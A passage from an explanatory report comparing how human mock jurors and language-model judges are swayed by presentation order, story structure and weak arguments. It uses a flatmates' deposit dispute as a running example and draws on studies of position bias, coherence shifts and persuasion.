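If the first-speaker advantage is real, the format of the debates may explain it. Participants learned about each mystery from the debaters, so the first speaker introduced the people and events and could shape how participants understood everything that followed. Participants also gave only one verdict, at the end, and Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in short, simple tasks judged that way. Finally, the last speaker couldn't introduce new evidence in rebuttal, whereas participants in the theft case were still getting new evidence near the end.

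As in the debates, the first account in the flatmates' prompt introduces the dispute to a judge that has no prior information about the worktop, the landlord or the deposit. But both accounts contain new facts, as the later evidence did in the theft case, so we can't tell from these studies which flatmate would benefit from going first.

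## How order affects model judges

A language model still has both A's and B's accounts available when it writes the verdict. Their order can nevertheless change the verdict, because it affects how the model represents each account.

### Why order matters when nothing is forgotten

Chatbots run on transformers, networks that split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Many layers update these numbers in turn. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains.

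Suppose a prompt contains A's account, then B's, then the question of who should pay:

1. The model encodes A's account without B's. When it processes "B won't pay", it has no information about the broken promise.
2. The model encodes B's account with A's in view, so its representation of the promise can reflect A's complaint.
3. The model encodes the question and writes its verdict with both accounts in view. But what it takes from A's account is a representation that it formed before B's account appeared.

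If the accounts swap places, the model encodes B's account alone instead of A's. The model therefore bases its verdict on different representations in each order, even though the words are the same.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can give early text more influence. In the first layer, the question's tokens receive information directly from each account. In later layers, they also receive information about A's account through B's tokens, which have already absorbed some of it. Information about B's account cannot reach the question through A's tokens.

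A toy version shows how quickly this adds up. Treat A's account, B's account and the question as one token each, and let every token divide its attention equally between itself and everything before it. After one layer, a third of the question's representation comes from each part. After two layers, A's share is the sum of what arrives directly, through B's account, and through the question's own earlier representation:

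A's share after two layers = ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 61%

| Layers | From A's account (first) | From B's account (second) | From the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, the very first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, while the share of a token at any later position *j* has a ceiling that shrinks with each layer *t*:

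share of token *j* ≤ *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)ε)ᵗ

Here *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The ceiling falls faster for larger *j*, so text near the start loses influence more slowly than text near the end.

This theorem covers attention alone. Real models also use position encodings, which represent where tokens are in the text, and common types favour nearby tokens. One type lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. This helps B's account, which comes second and is therefore closer to the verdict. Wu and colleagues find a trade-off between this advantage for nearby text within a layer and the growing influence of early text across layers.

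*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) points out that models also tend to give a lot of attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. In a chatbot, they usually belong to the developer's instructions, so this attention goes to neither flatmate.

The theory doesn't predict who wins. A model that draws more heavily on A's account won't necessarily favor A, because it might detect that the account never mentions reporting the burn.

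*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) provides more direct evidence from editing the internal activity of 41 open-weight judge models while they ran. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which attend to the text in different ways. When the researchers switched off the heads they had linked to position, position bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. At least some of the bias therefore depends on identifiable attention heads.

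A judge can also give the wrong verdict when its internal activity contains the information for a better one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked better on the surface. Averaged over both orders, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 46% of the time. A small classifier applied to the judges' internal activity agreed 69% of the time, even after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. It scored 51% on shuffled labels. This suggests that a bad verdict need not come from losing track of one text, though it doesn't prove that the judges used the information.

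### What written reasoning changes

When a model reasons in writing before its verdict, it does so after reading both accounts. If it restates A's complaint next to the broken promise, it processes the complaint again with B's account in context, which is close to rereading it. But its first few sentences also influence everything it writes afterwards, so an early lean toward one side could grow.

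Experiments have found both improvement and harm. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off, and found that thinking made verdicts more robust to every bias it tested, including answer order. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, telling four small models to explain their reasoning before making economic choices increased their position bias:

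| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

Zero means no bias, so Qwen's bias became stronger and changed direction. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges comparing two answers without written reasoning had fewer extreme shifts in judgment when the order changed, though their average shift was sometimes larger.

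These results may differ because a model with a built-in thinking mode is trained to reason and may use the extra text to check both sides, while a small model told to explain itself may just defend its first guess. Training a model to reason doesn't eliminate order effects, though. *J1* (2025), which trained a family of judges to reason, still trained them on both orders and rewarded consistent verdicts.

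A judge model's persuasive explanation doesn't show that order had no influence on its verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to read judge models' explanations without seeing the answers being compared. The models often argued clearly for verdicts that disagreed with the human preference, since readers could identify the verdict from 87% of these explanations.

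### From a first-answer lean to a mixed picture

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to measure position bias in judge models, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question, then showed the answers to the judges in both orders. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all had a strong position bias, and most favoured the answer shown first.

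The direction of the order effect varies across more recent measurements. In *PRIMEAPE*, twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers to everyday requests in seven languages. They rated relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie. On average, they chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, chose whichever came second in 4.2%, and kept the same verdict in 64.8%. In the remaining 16%, they must have called a tie in one order only. The table shows results for seven of the twelve judges.

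| Judge model | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

Smaller and older models account for most of the average lean toward the first slot, while GPT-5 leaned toward the second. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the changed verdicts are probably due to random variation between runs. That variation can't explain the gap between 15.0% and 4.2%, because it would shift verdicts toward either slot equally often.

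Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, found a much stronger lean. They asked each model to compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries and give a one-letter verdict, with ties allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38, and the estimated bias was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o mini was in between, at 273 and 27.

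Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself in only 0.13% of Ayyagari's reruns on one benchmark. The tasks were different, but the two results suggest that a judge can look almost perfectly consistent when the prompt stays the same and still depend heavily on order.

GPT-4o mini's order bias changes direction between experiments. It favoured the first answer in *PRIMEAPE* and in Yagubyan's tests, where the first answer won most runs on 21 of 29 questions. It favoured the second when judging news summaries in *BayesJudge*. A developer who measures a model's order bias on one task therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

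### The effect of prompt layout

Zarei and colleagues show that the rest of the prompt can also reverse which position a judge favors. In their November 2026 study, four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries of science articles from *The Guardian* and had to name a winner. The researchers first made the summaries similar in length, because the longer one had been winning 74% of the time. They then placed the article either before or after the two summaries.

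| Judge model | Article before: first / second slot won both times | Flip rate | Article after: first / second slot won both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 53% | 7.2% / 25.5% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 28% | 10.2% / 35.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 27% | 8.4% / 40.2% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 25% | 11.3% / 12.3% | 24% |

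Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight rows of results, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article, though the difference was one point for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last. When the article moved from before the summaries to after them, DeepSeek went from overwhelmingly favouring the first summary to clearly favouring the second.

Noise explains little of this flipping for most of the judges. With the article last, identical reruns changed 1.6% of verdicts for GPT-4o mini, 4.1% for DeepSeek and 12.8% for GPT-5 mini, all far below their flip rates. Noise could explain more of the flips for GPT-OSS-120b, where reruns changed 14.9% of verdicts and the flip rate was 24%.

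A dispute prompt may also contain a shared document, such as the tenancy agreement or the flatmates' text messages. By analogy, putting the document before the accounts might help the person whose account comes first, and putting it after them might help the person whose account comes second. This is a guess, because Zarei and colleagues tested only summaries.

Some of the lean may not come from comparing two texts. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models grade one text at a time by choosing from a list of five scores, and varied the order of the list. A model with no position bias would choose each place on the list 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each close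 to 20% of the time.

A judge might favour an answer label rather than the account it marks. In both summary experiments, the first summary was always labelled "A" and the second "B", so swapping the summaries can't show whether a judge prefers the second text or the letter B. Telling these apart would require varying the labels and the order independently.

### Letting the judge call it even

Zarei and colleagues found that allowing judges to answer "Equal" often made their verdicts less consistent. The share of pairs that received different verdicts in the two orders rose in six of eight settings. The option should have helped if judges were using position to break ties.

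With the article first, offering GPT-5 mini an "Equal" option reduced outright reversals from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. But in another 26.4%, the model answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. DeepSeek chose "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs in the same layout, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%, so offering the option changed which winner it picked.

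"Equal" worked better when the judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary and then compared them on accuracy, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding "Equal" and the written analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with using the four criteria alone. But the criteria alone had usually increased disagreement. For GPT-4o mini with the article last, disagreement was 46% under the simple forced choice, 82% with the four criteria, and 36% with the four criteria, "Equal" and the written analysis. Compared with the simple forced choice, the full method reduced disagreement in seven settings and increased it in one.

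The improvement also came largely from judges declining to choose a winner. With the full method, they answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues didn't test whether these verdicts agreed better with human judgment. In the flatmates' quarrel, "equal" would itself be a verdict, implying that each owes £300, and a judge could give it in both orders and still be wrong.

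### Frequent flips without an average lean

Order can affect a judge's choices even when its average lean is near zero. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot in both orders about as often as it chose the second slot in both, but its winner still changed between orders in 24% of pairs. That is about nine points above its rerun noise, so order probably helped the first summary in some pairs and the second in others. The same model did lean toward one slot when the article came first.

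In *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen3-32B also had almost no lean but changed 32% of its verdicts when the order changed. Only about a third of those changes reversed the winner, and the rest were between a winner and a tie. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4.1 mini had no significant lean across 29 questions, but position significantly affected its verdicts on 24 of them.

A simplified version of the equations in *BayesJudge* shows how this can happen, and why close cases flip most. Let *m* be how strongly the merits favour A, and *b* be the advantage of coming first, both in log odds. If ties aren't allowed:

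log odds for A when A comes first = *m* + *b*

log odds for A when A comes second = *m* − *b*

Suppose *b* is 1. In an evenly balanced dispute (*m* = 0), A wins 73% of the time when first and 27% when second, and swapping the accounts changes the winner 61% of the time. Rerunning the same prompt would change it 39% of the time. In a one-sided dispute (*m* = 4), A wins 99% of the time when first and 95% when second, and swapping changes the winner only 5% of the time. The advantage of coming first (*b*) is the same in both disputes, but it often decides the winner only in the close one.

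If *b* is +1 in half of the evenly balanced disputes and −1 in the other half, the average lean is zero, but the flip rate is still 61%. Zhang and colleagues give each judge a single value of *b* for every comparison, so their method would estimate it as roughly zero and miss these flips.

Measurements generally support the link between order effects and closeness. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues found that even with the "Equal" option and the written analysis, order changed a median of 43% of verdicts on which summary was more informative, compared with 4% on which was more fluent. Judges often called the summaries equally fluent, but to compare informativeness they had to weigh one set of facts against another.

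Similar wording is a poor measure of how evenly matched two texts are. In the same study, the pairs whose verdicts flipped were only negligibly more similar in wording and structure than the pairs whose verdicts didn't, but all the summaries were very alike, which left little room for a difference. Two accounts of a quarrel can also be evenly matched with almost nothing in common, as when one is about a hot pan and the other about a broken promise.

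### Evidence from debates and disputes

All of these flip rates come from tasks in which models judged which summary or answer was better, not who was at fault in a dispute. A model comparing summaries can check both against the article, but a model judging a dispute often has only the two accounts.

*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) is a little closer to this report's question because it gives its judges two opposing sides. Copies of GPT-4o argue over whether a news story is real or fake, with opening statements, rebuttals, free debate and closing statements. One judge model writes a neutral summary of the debate. Five others then each divide seven points between the sides, for factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics.

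The researchers reversed the speaking order for 100 fake stories and 100 real ones. The verdict changed for 7 of the fake stories and 5 of the real ones. In a separate test, they renamed the "Affirmative" and "Negative" sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic", which changed the verdict for 5 fake stories and 4 real ones. Every changed verdict in both tests involved a score shift of at most 5 out of 35 points, so the verdict changed only in close debates.

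Han and colleagues conclude that their system resists order effects, and their results fit that conclusion. But they didn't rerun the debates unchanged, so we don't know how many verdicts would have changed by chance. The name change gives a rough idea, since it altered 4.5% of verdicts. Changing the speaking order altered 6%, a difference of only three stories out of 200.

Reversing the speakers also made the models argue again, so the content could change along with the order, unlike when two fixed accounts are swapped. The neutral summary and the separate scores may have reduced order effects too, but the experiment didn't test each one individually.

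For disputes between people or parties, the evidence is thinner. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in appeal cases, which changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. They attribute this to order, because almost all the judges varied substantially less when they decided without arguments. But if rerun noise is calculated as 2*p*(1 − *p*), the effect is clear for only a few of the judges. In Ben Natan and Tsur's bets between a user and a friend, the user did better when speaking last. Judges in both experiments tended to favor the second position over the first, but neither experiment used two first-hand accounts of a personal quarrel.

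### How model judges compare with mock jurors

| | Mock jurors | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Often favour the last account, especially when they judge along the way, but sometimes the first | Varies with the model, the task and the layout of the prompt |
| Effect of closeness | Order should matter most when both sides have strong evidence | Flips are most common when the judge has trouble telling which side is better |
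| Ability to reread | Often none, though order effects also appear in people with printed booklets | The whole prompt stays available, but later text can't change how the model encoded earlier text |
| Likely cause | Reacting to a belief already formed, early impressions, and sometimes memory | Attention patterns, position encodings, and a preference for certain answer options |

Neither people nor judge models consistently favour the side presented first or the side presented last, but different factors change which one they favour. For mock jurors, the effect depends on when they have to state an opinion and how complicated the case is. People judging Liu and colleagues' AI debates seemed to favour the first speaker, whereas people in many simulated trials favoured the last. For judge models, moving an article from one end of the prompt to the other can be enough to reverse the order bias.

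A juror who learns about the promise can reread A's complaint and understand it differently. A model can still refer back to the complaint after reading about the promise, but its representation of the complaint doesn't take the promise into account. The model can form one that does only by processing the complaint again later in the text, for instance by restating it in written reasoning.

Jurors and model judges differ most in why they favor the first account. According to research reviewed in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), jurors may form a leaning as early as the opening remarks and then reinforce the story they built from that first impression. A model's lean toward the first account would look the same from outside, but it could come from attention heads or a preference for the letter A. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that editing a model judge's activity a little over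 halfway through its layers could change the verdict. This isn't evidence that the model formed an opinion before processing both accounts, because every layer processes the whole prompt.

Close cases flip in both groups partly because a small shift changes the winner only when the two sides are nearly level. A test with two weak accounts would separate the explanations better. In the belief-adjustment model of human judgment, if each side's evidence moves a person 10% of the available distance instead of 60%, the gap between the two orders shrinks from 0.36 to 0.01. A judge model that chooses by position when it can't find a difference should instead flip most when neither account contains much evidence. If both flatmates wrote only a vague sentence or two, order should barely change a mock juror's estimate of who was to blame, but it could easily decide the model's verdict.

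## How the better-told story gains an advantage

B could give the chatbot the same facts in two ways. In the first version, told in chronological order, B burns the worktop and tells A that evening, A promises to report it but doesn't, and the landlord later charges £600 for damage that a £150 repair would have fixed. The second version starts with the £600 charge, goes back to the burn, then gives the price of the repair and ends with A's promise. An impartial judge should give both versions the same weight. In a well-known experiment, mock jurors gave more weight to evidence presented in the order the events happened, even though they heard both sides in full.

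### The story model

The experiment was a test of the story model, a theory of how jurors reach verdicts. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide the decision into three stages:

1. The juror builds a story from the evidence. Trial evidence arrives in pieces, out of sequence and with gaps. The juror arranges the pieces into a chain of causes and intentions, and fills the gaps from general knowledge of how people behave.
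2. The juror learns the possible verdicts, usually from the judge's instructions at the end. Each verdict is a list of requirements, such as a particular action, state of mind or set of circumstances.
3. The juror picks the verdict whose requirements best fit the story. If the story doesn't meet all the requirements for guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

(Nancy Pennington, who developed this model with Reid Hastie, is not the D. C. Pennington who varied the order of witnesses in 1982.)

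In the belief-adjustment model, each item of evidence moves a running estimate up or down, whereas in the story model an item matters because of its place in a chain of events. For example, B telling A about the burn means little alone, but it matters a great deal once the judge learns that A promised to pass the information on.

In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington describe three qualities that affect how a juror judges a story. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence has three parts: the story should not contradict itself or evidence the juror believes (consistency), it should fit what the juror knows about how such events usually go (plausibility), and it should not leave out important events or motives (completeness). Uniqueness means that no other coherent story explains the same evidence. Coverage and coherence decide whether the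 juror accepts the story, and all three affect the juror's confidence in it.

These principles suggest why hearing both sides should help. A's story covers everything the judge knows until B mentions the promise, which A's story can't explain. B also offers a rival explanation, so A's is no longer unique.

But coherence is only a rough guide to truth. B may be telling the truth and still leave a gap in the story because B doesn't know why A never told the landlord, whereas a liar can invent a motive. Plausibility also depends on who is judging. In an analysis of the Simpson trial that they call speculative, Hastie and Pennington suggest that Black Americans found it easier than white Americans to believe that police had planted evidence, because they knew of more cases of police misconduct.

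People seem to think in stories when they judge disputes. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative of the events, three worked through the legal requirements, and two fitted no category. None relied mainly on a list of points for and against. Only one of the 20 fully considered every requirement in the judge's instructions, so the second and third stages may be much less thorough than the first.

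### The same statements in two arrangements

Pennington and Hastie's earlier studies couldn't show that stories cause verdicts. In interviews, jurors who chose different verdicts had also built different stories, though they understood the verdict options in much the same way. In a memory test, people were more likely to "recognise" sentences from the story that matched their verdict, including sentences they hadn't heard. But the results would be the same if people chose a verdict for some other reason and then built a story to justify it.

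Pennington and Hastie tested causation by varying how easy each side's story was to build. They recorded a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, which claimed self-defence. They put each side's sentences in either story order, which followed the events, or witness order, which followed the order in which witnesses gave the evidence at the original trial. All 130 students in the experiment heard the same 100 sentences, with the prosecution's half first, and then chose between murder and not guilty.

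| Share who chose "guilty" | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution had story order and 31% when only the defence did. Missing information can't explain this, because every student heard both sides in full. Chance is also a poor explanation, since with about 32 students in each group, the 47-point gap is more than four times its standard error.

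The effects of the two sides' arrangements can be compared by converting the percentages to odds. On average, story order for the prosecution multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by about 2.6, and story order for the defence divided them by about 3.1. When both sides had it, the effects nearly cancelled:

odds of "guilty" with both in story order ≈ (63 / 37) × (2.6 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 to 1, or 59%

Students also rated evidence as stronger when it was in story order. Their rating of each side depended partly on how the other side's evidence was arranged, so a poorly arranged defence made the prosecution's case look better.

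The two matched conditions suggest that presenting both accounts in the same form could be a remedy. Conviction rates were similar whether both sides had story order or neither did, so the problem seems to be the mismatch. But the difference between the two rates, 59% and 63%, has a standard error of about 12 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points.

Matching the accounts also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. It removes an advantage unrelated to the merits, but the experiment had no independent standard for judging whether 59% or 63% was closer to the right conviction rate.

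Students given both sides in story order were also more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and they take it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. But the result fits their uniqueness principle badly, since two coherent stories should leave a juror less sure of either. Rewriting two accounts as clear narratives is therefore likely to make a judge more confident, but not necessarily more accurate.

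The experiment doesn't show why story order helped. Jurors may prefer evidence that forms a coherent story, which is the story model's explanation, or they may have understood and remembered less of the scrambled evidence. They listened to a recording, so they couldn't go back to work out the sequence. A judge who can reread both accounts might be less affected.

A side can also help jurors build its story by telling it in advance. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40% after one that previewed the defence's. The result was statistically significant, but the published figures are consistent with only 20 people in each group.

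### How an emerging verdict changes the evidence

Judges also re-rate the evidence to fit the verdict they are reaching, which is called a coherence shift. For example, a judge might come to see the promise as a vague remark if they are starting to favour A, or as a firm commitment if they are starting to favour B.

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Holyoak and Simon measured these shifts with a fictional lawsuit. Quest, a software company, sues a shareholder called Smith for libel, claiming that his negative message on an investors' bulletin board caused the company's collapse. Each side makes six arguments. Three concern the facts, such as whether Smith acted out of spite. The others concern law or policy, such as whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

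Before learning about the case, 54 students rated similar claims in unrelated settings on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Thirty of them also stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments before the final verdict. The experimenters told this group to wait for an important ruling by another judge, then announced that it wasn't coming.

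In the main analysis of 48 students, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Despite this near-even split, 75% rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of the arguments had shifted to support whichever verdict they reached.

A simple calculation shows how such shifts can turn a balanced case into a confident verdict. Suppose each flatmate has two points, and each point doubles the odds in that flatmate's favour. The four points cancel, and the odds stay even. Now suppose that a judge who has begun to favour A treats A's points as tripling the odds and B's as multiplying them by only 1.5:

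odds for A = (3 × 3) / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1

The judge is now 80% sure that A is right, with no new evidence. A judge who started out favouring B would be 80% sure that B is right.

Some re-rating is reasonable. If a text message proves that A made the promise, a judge should probably trust B more on other points too. But whether the internet resembles a newspaper has nothing to do with whether Smith was spiteful, so a judge has no good reason to change those two ratings together. The students also remembered their original ratings as closer to their final ones than they were, which would make the shift hard for them to notice.

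Holyoak and Simon argue that these shifts help produce the decision and don't just justify it afterwards. According to Simon et al. (2004), most of the change in that study came before students committed to a verdict. But the students had already stated a leaning by then, so they may still have formed an opinion before the shift. The main analysis also left out six students who changed sides between their leaning and their verdict.

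Coherence shifts don't favour a particular side. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that the pattern of shifts stayed the same when researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When people changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match. Engel and colleagues found shifts of about the same size whatever the order of the evidence. In a two-party dispute, these shifts could amplify an advantage that one side gained for a bad reason, such as a better-arranged story.

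In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) offer a similar explanation for a wide range of biases. They describe the search for coherence as generally useful but likely to go wrong when incorrect or overweighted elements dominate. A judge needs some way to combine conflicting evidence, but the same process can spread an early mistake to the rest of the judgment.

### Attempts to reduce coherence shifts

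Simon (2004) argues in *A Third View of the Black Box* that better trial procedures could reduce the errors that this kind of reasoning causes. The few attempts to reduce them have had little success. In *It Must Have Been Him*, Carbone (2015) presented the evidence in a criminal case to 306 mock jurors in random order and had them rate it at several points. The ratings became more consistent with one another and with the jurors' early leanings, which also affected how the jurors interpreted ambiguous evidence that came later.

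Carbone had some participants justify their decisions and some play devil's advocate as they considered each piece of evidence. Neither of these common remedies reduced the shifts. This is a reason to doubt that telling a judge model to "consider both sides carefully" would be enough, though models may respond differently than people did.

A separate experiment varied when participants read the defence's case. Reading it immediately after the prosecution's, instead of after a delay, slightly reduced coherence effects, but only among participants who acquitted. This result is the most relevant to joint presentation, which also puts the second account straight after the first. However, the effect was marginal (*p* = 0.09) and limited to one subgroup, so it could easily be due to chance.

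Carbone found no coherence shifts among practising public defenders, which suggests that the shifts aren't inevitable. Experience might protect the defenders, or they might approach a case differently because their job is to defend one side.

### When a weak defence is worse than none

Adding B's account to A's can make people more confident that A is right. McKenzie, Lee and Chen's *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002) reports four experiments in which people heard both sides of a dispute. A case that weakly supported its own side when judged independently often made them more confident that the other side was right. The stronger the first case, the more likely a weak second case was to backfire.

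McKenzie, Lee and Chen explain this by proposing that people compare a case with a demanding standard. In the belief-adjustment model, where evidence of strength *s* changes a belief by *w*(*s* − *R*), that standard is the reference point *R*. Suppose that a strong case from A raises it to 0.4 for B:

B's case has strength 0.6: change in support for B = *w*(0.6 − 0.4) = +0.2*w*

B's case has strength 0.2: change in support for B = *w*(0.2 − 0.4) = −0.2*w*

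The weaker case still contains some evidence for B, but it falls short of what the judge expected.

In a 2008 review, Hastie credits this work with showing that jurors convict more often after a weak defence than after no defence. The evidence for an effect on verdicts is less certain than for an effect on confidence. When Hastie ran a similar comparison in the 1990s, 48% to 54% of mock jurors convicted after a weak defence story and 42% to 45% after none, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

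If A's account is strong and B's is poor, presenting both could leave B worse off than if the judge had heard only A, which limits the claim that hearing both sides helps. The judge isn't always wrong to count B's poor account against B, because, as Barnett and colleagues argue, a weak argument can be a sign that the advocate has nothing better.

This inference is reasonable only if B chose what to say. Suppose A writes B's side from memory as "B says I should have told the landlord." A judge might conclude that B has no better argument, when A has left out the promise and the £150 repair. A could do this unintentionally, and the prompt would still look balanced because it mentions both sides.

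### Defendants' statements and model jurors

Simulated trials offer some evidence that adding a party's own account can backfire with language models too. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, published in 2026, introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 controversial criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant sought an acquittal or a lesser charge.

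The statement made the average verdict more severe for 15 of the 20 models. The table shows how it changed the decisions of four of them.

| Model | More lenient | More severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Random variation between runs could explain GPT-5.5's nearly equal changes in each direction, but it is less likely to explain the uneven changes in the other three models.

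A harsher verdict may reflect information that the statements added, rather than the model treating a weak defence as worse than none. Some statements contained admissions. One Claude Haiku 4.5 juror in a bribery case cited the defendant's "own admission", and several Claude Sonnet 4.6 jurors said that inconsistent statements had damaged the defendant's credibility. Other jurors treated remorse as a sign of guilt, which is harder to justify, because an innocent person can also regret that someone died.

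Most models left about 70% to 80% of their decisions unchanged. The paper compares this with evidence that human jurors make up their minds early and resist later information. But the models appear to have made the two decisions in separate prompts. If so, they had no earlier verdict to stick to when they read the statement, and an unchanged verdict may just mean the statement added little.

In the paper's human comparison, twelve people judged 25 of the cases without the statement, then read it and judged them again. They kept 70% of their decisions, which is within the models' range of 62% to 89% on the same cases. Unlike the models, though, the people had a first impression to overcome.

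In most of the models, a statement made the verdict more lenient when the defendant's background suited the juror's assigned politics, and this effect was more consistent than those of emotion or remorse. The prompt told the models that their assigned background might affect their decision, so they may have been acting out a bias they wouldn't otherwise show.

### What persuades people and models

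*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people on real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view.

The models agreed with the posters only slightly more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Longer replies were more persuasive to both people and models. A longer reply may contain better reasons, so this doesn't show that people or models were responding to length alone.

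Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 41.7% of the time and models 24.3% of the time on average. Only about 60 replies, or 1% of the total, were purely emotional, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to experience or authority persuaded models more often than posters (49.1% versus 42.9%). If models judge disputes in the same way, a moving account might help B less with a chatbot than with a human, and a claim to expertise might help more.

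People were also more likely to change their minds when a reply used different vocabulary from the original post, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of new content, but models were less likely to. In the flatmates' quarrel, B's most important point is a promise that A never mentioned. A judge model that prefers replies close to the original topic might give that promise too little weight, though an argument about someone's opinion is quite different from a dispute over what happened.

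The model's role had a large effect on how easily it was persuaded. All eight models were harder to persuade when they predicted the reaction of the person who had written the post, as outside observers, than when they played that person. Observing made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more sceptical but no more accurate. It accepted about 80% of replies when playing the poster and about 20% when observing, with error rates of 46% and 47%.

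This matters when a prompt has the model imagine how each party feels before ruling. Playing A might make the model more receptive to whatever it reads next, but the experiment didn't test that. The models saw one reply at a time and never had to choose between two stories, so the results on length, emotion and style aren't evidence of a coherence shift. Suttle and Lillis's finding that some model advocates win more often than others isn't evidence of one either, since a stronger advocate may raise better points.

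### A lean toward complainants

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on real disputes with known outcomes. In one set of 351 disputes over internet domain names, a trademark owner (the complainant) wanted a name that someone else (the respondent) had registered. The complainant had won 67% of them. The models read a summary of the agreed facts, the points in dispute and each side's arguments, then named the stronger party.

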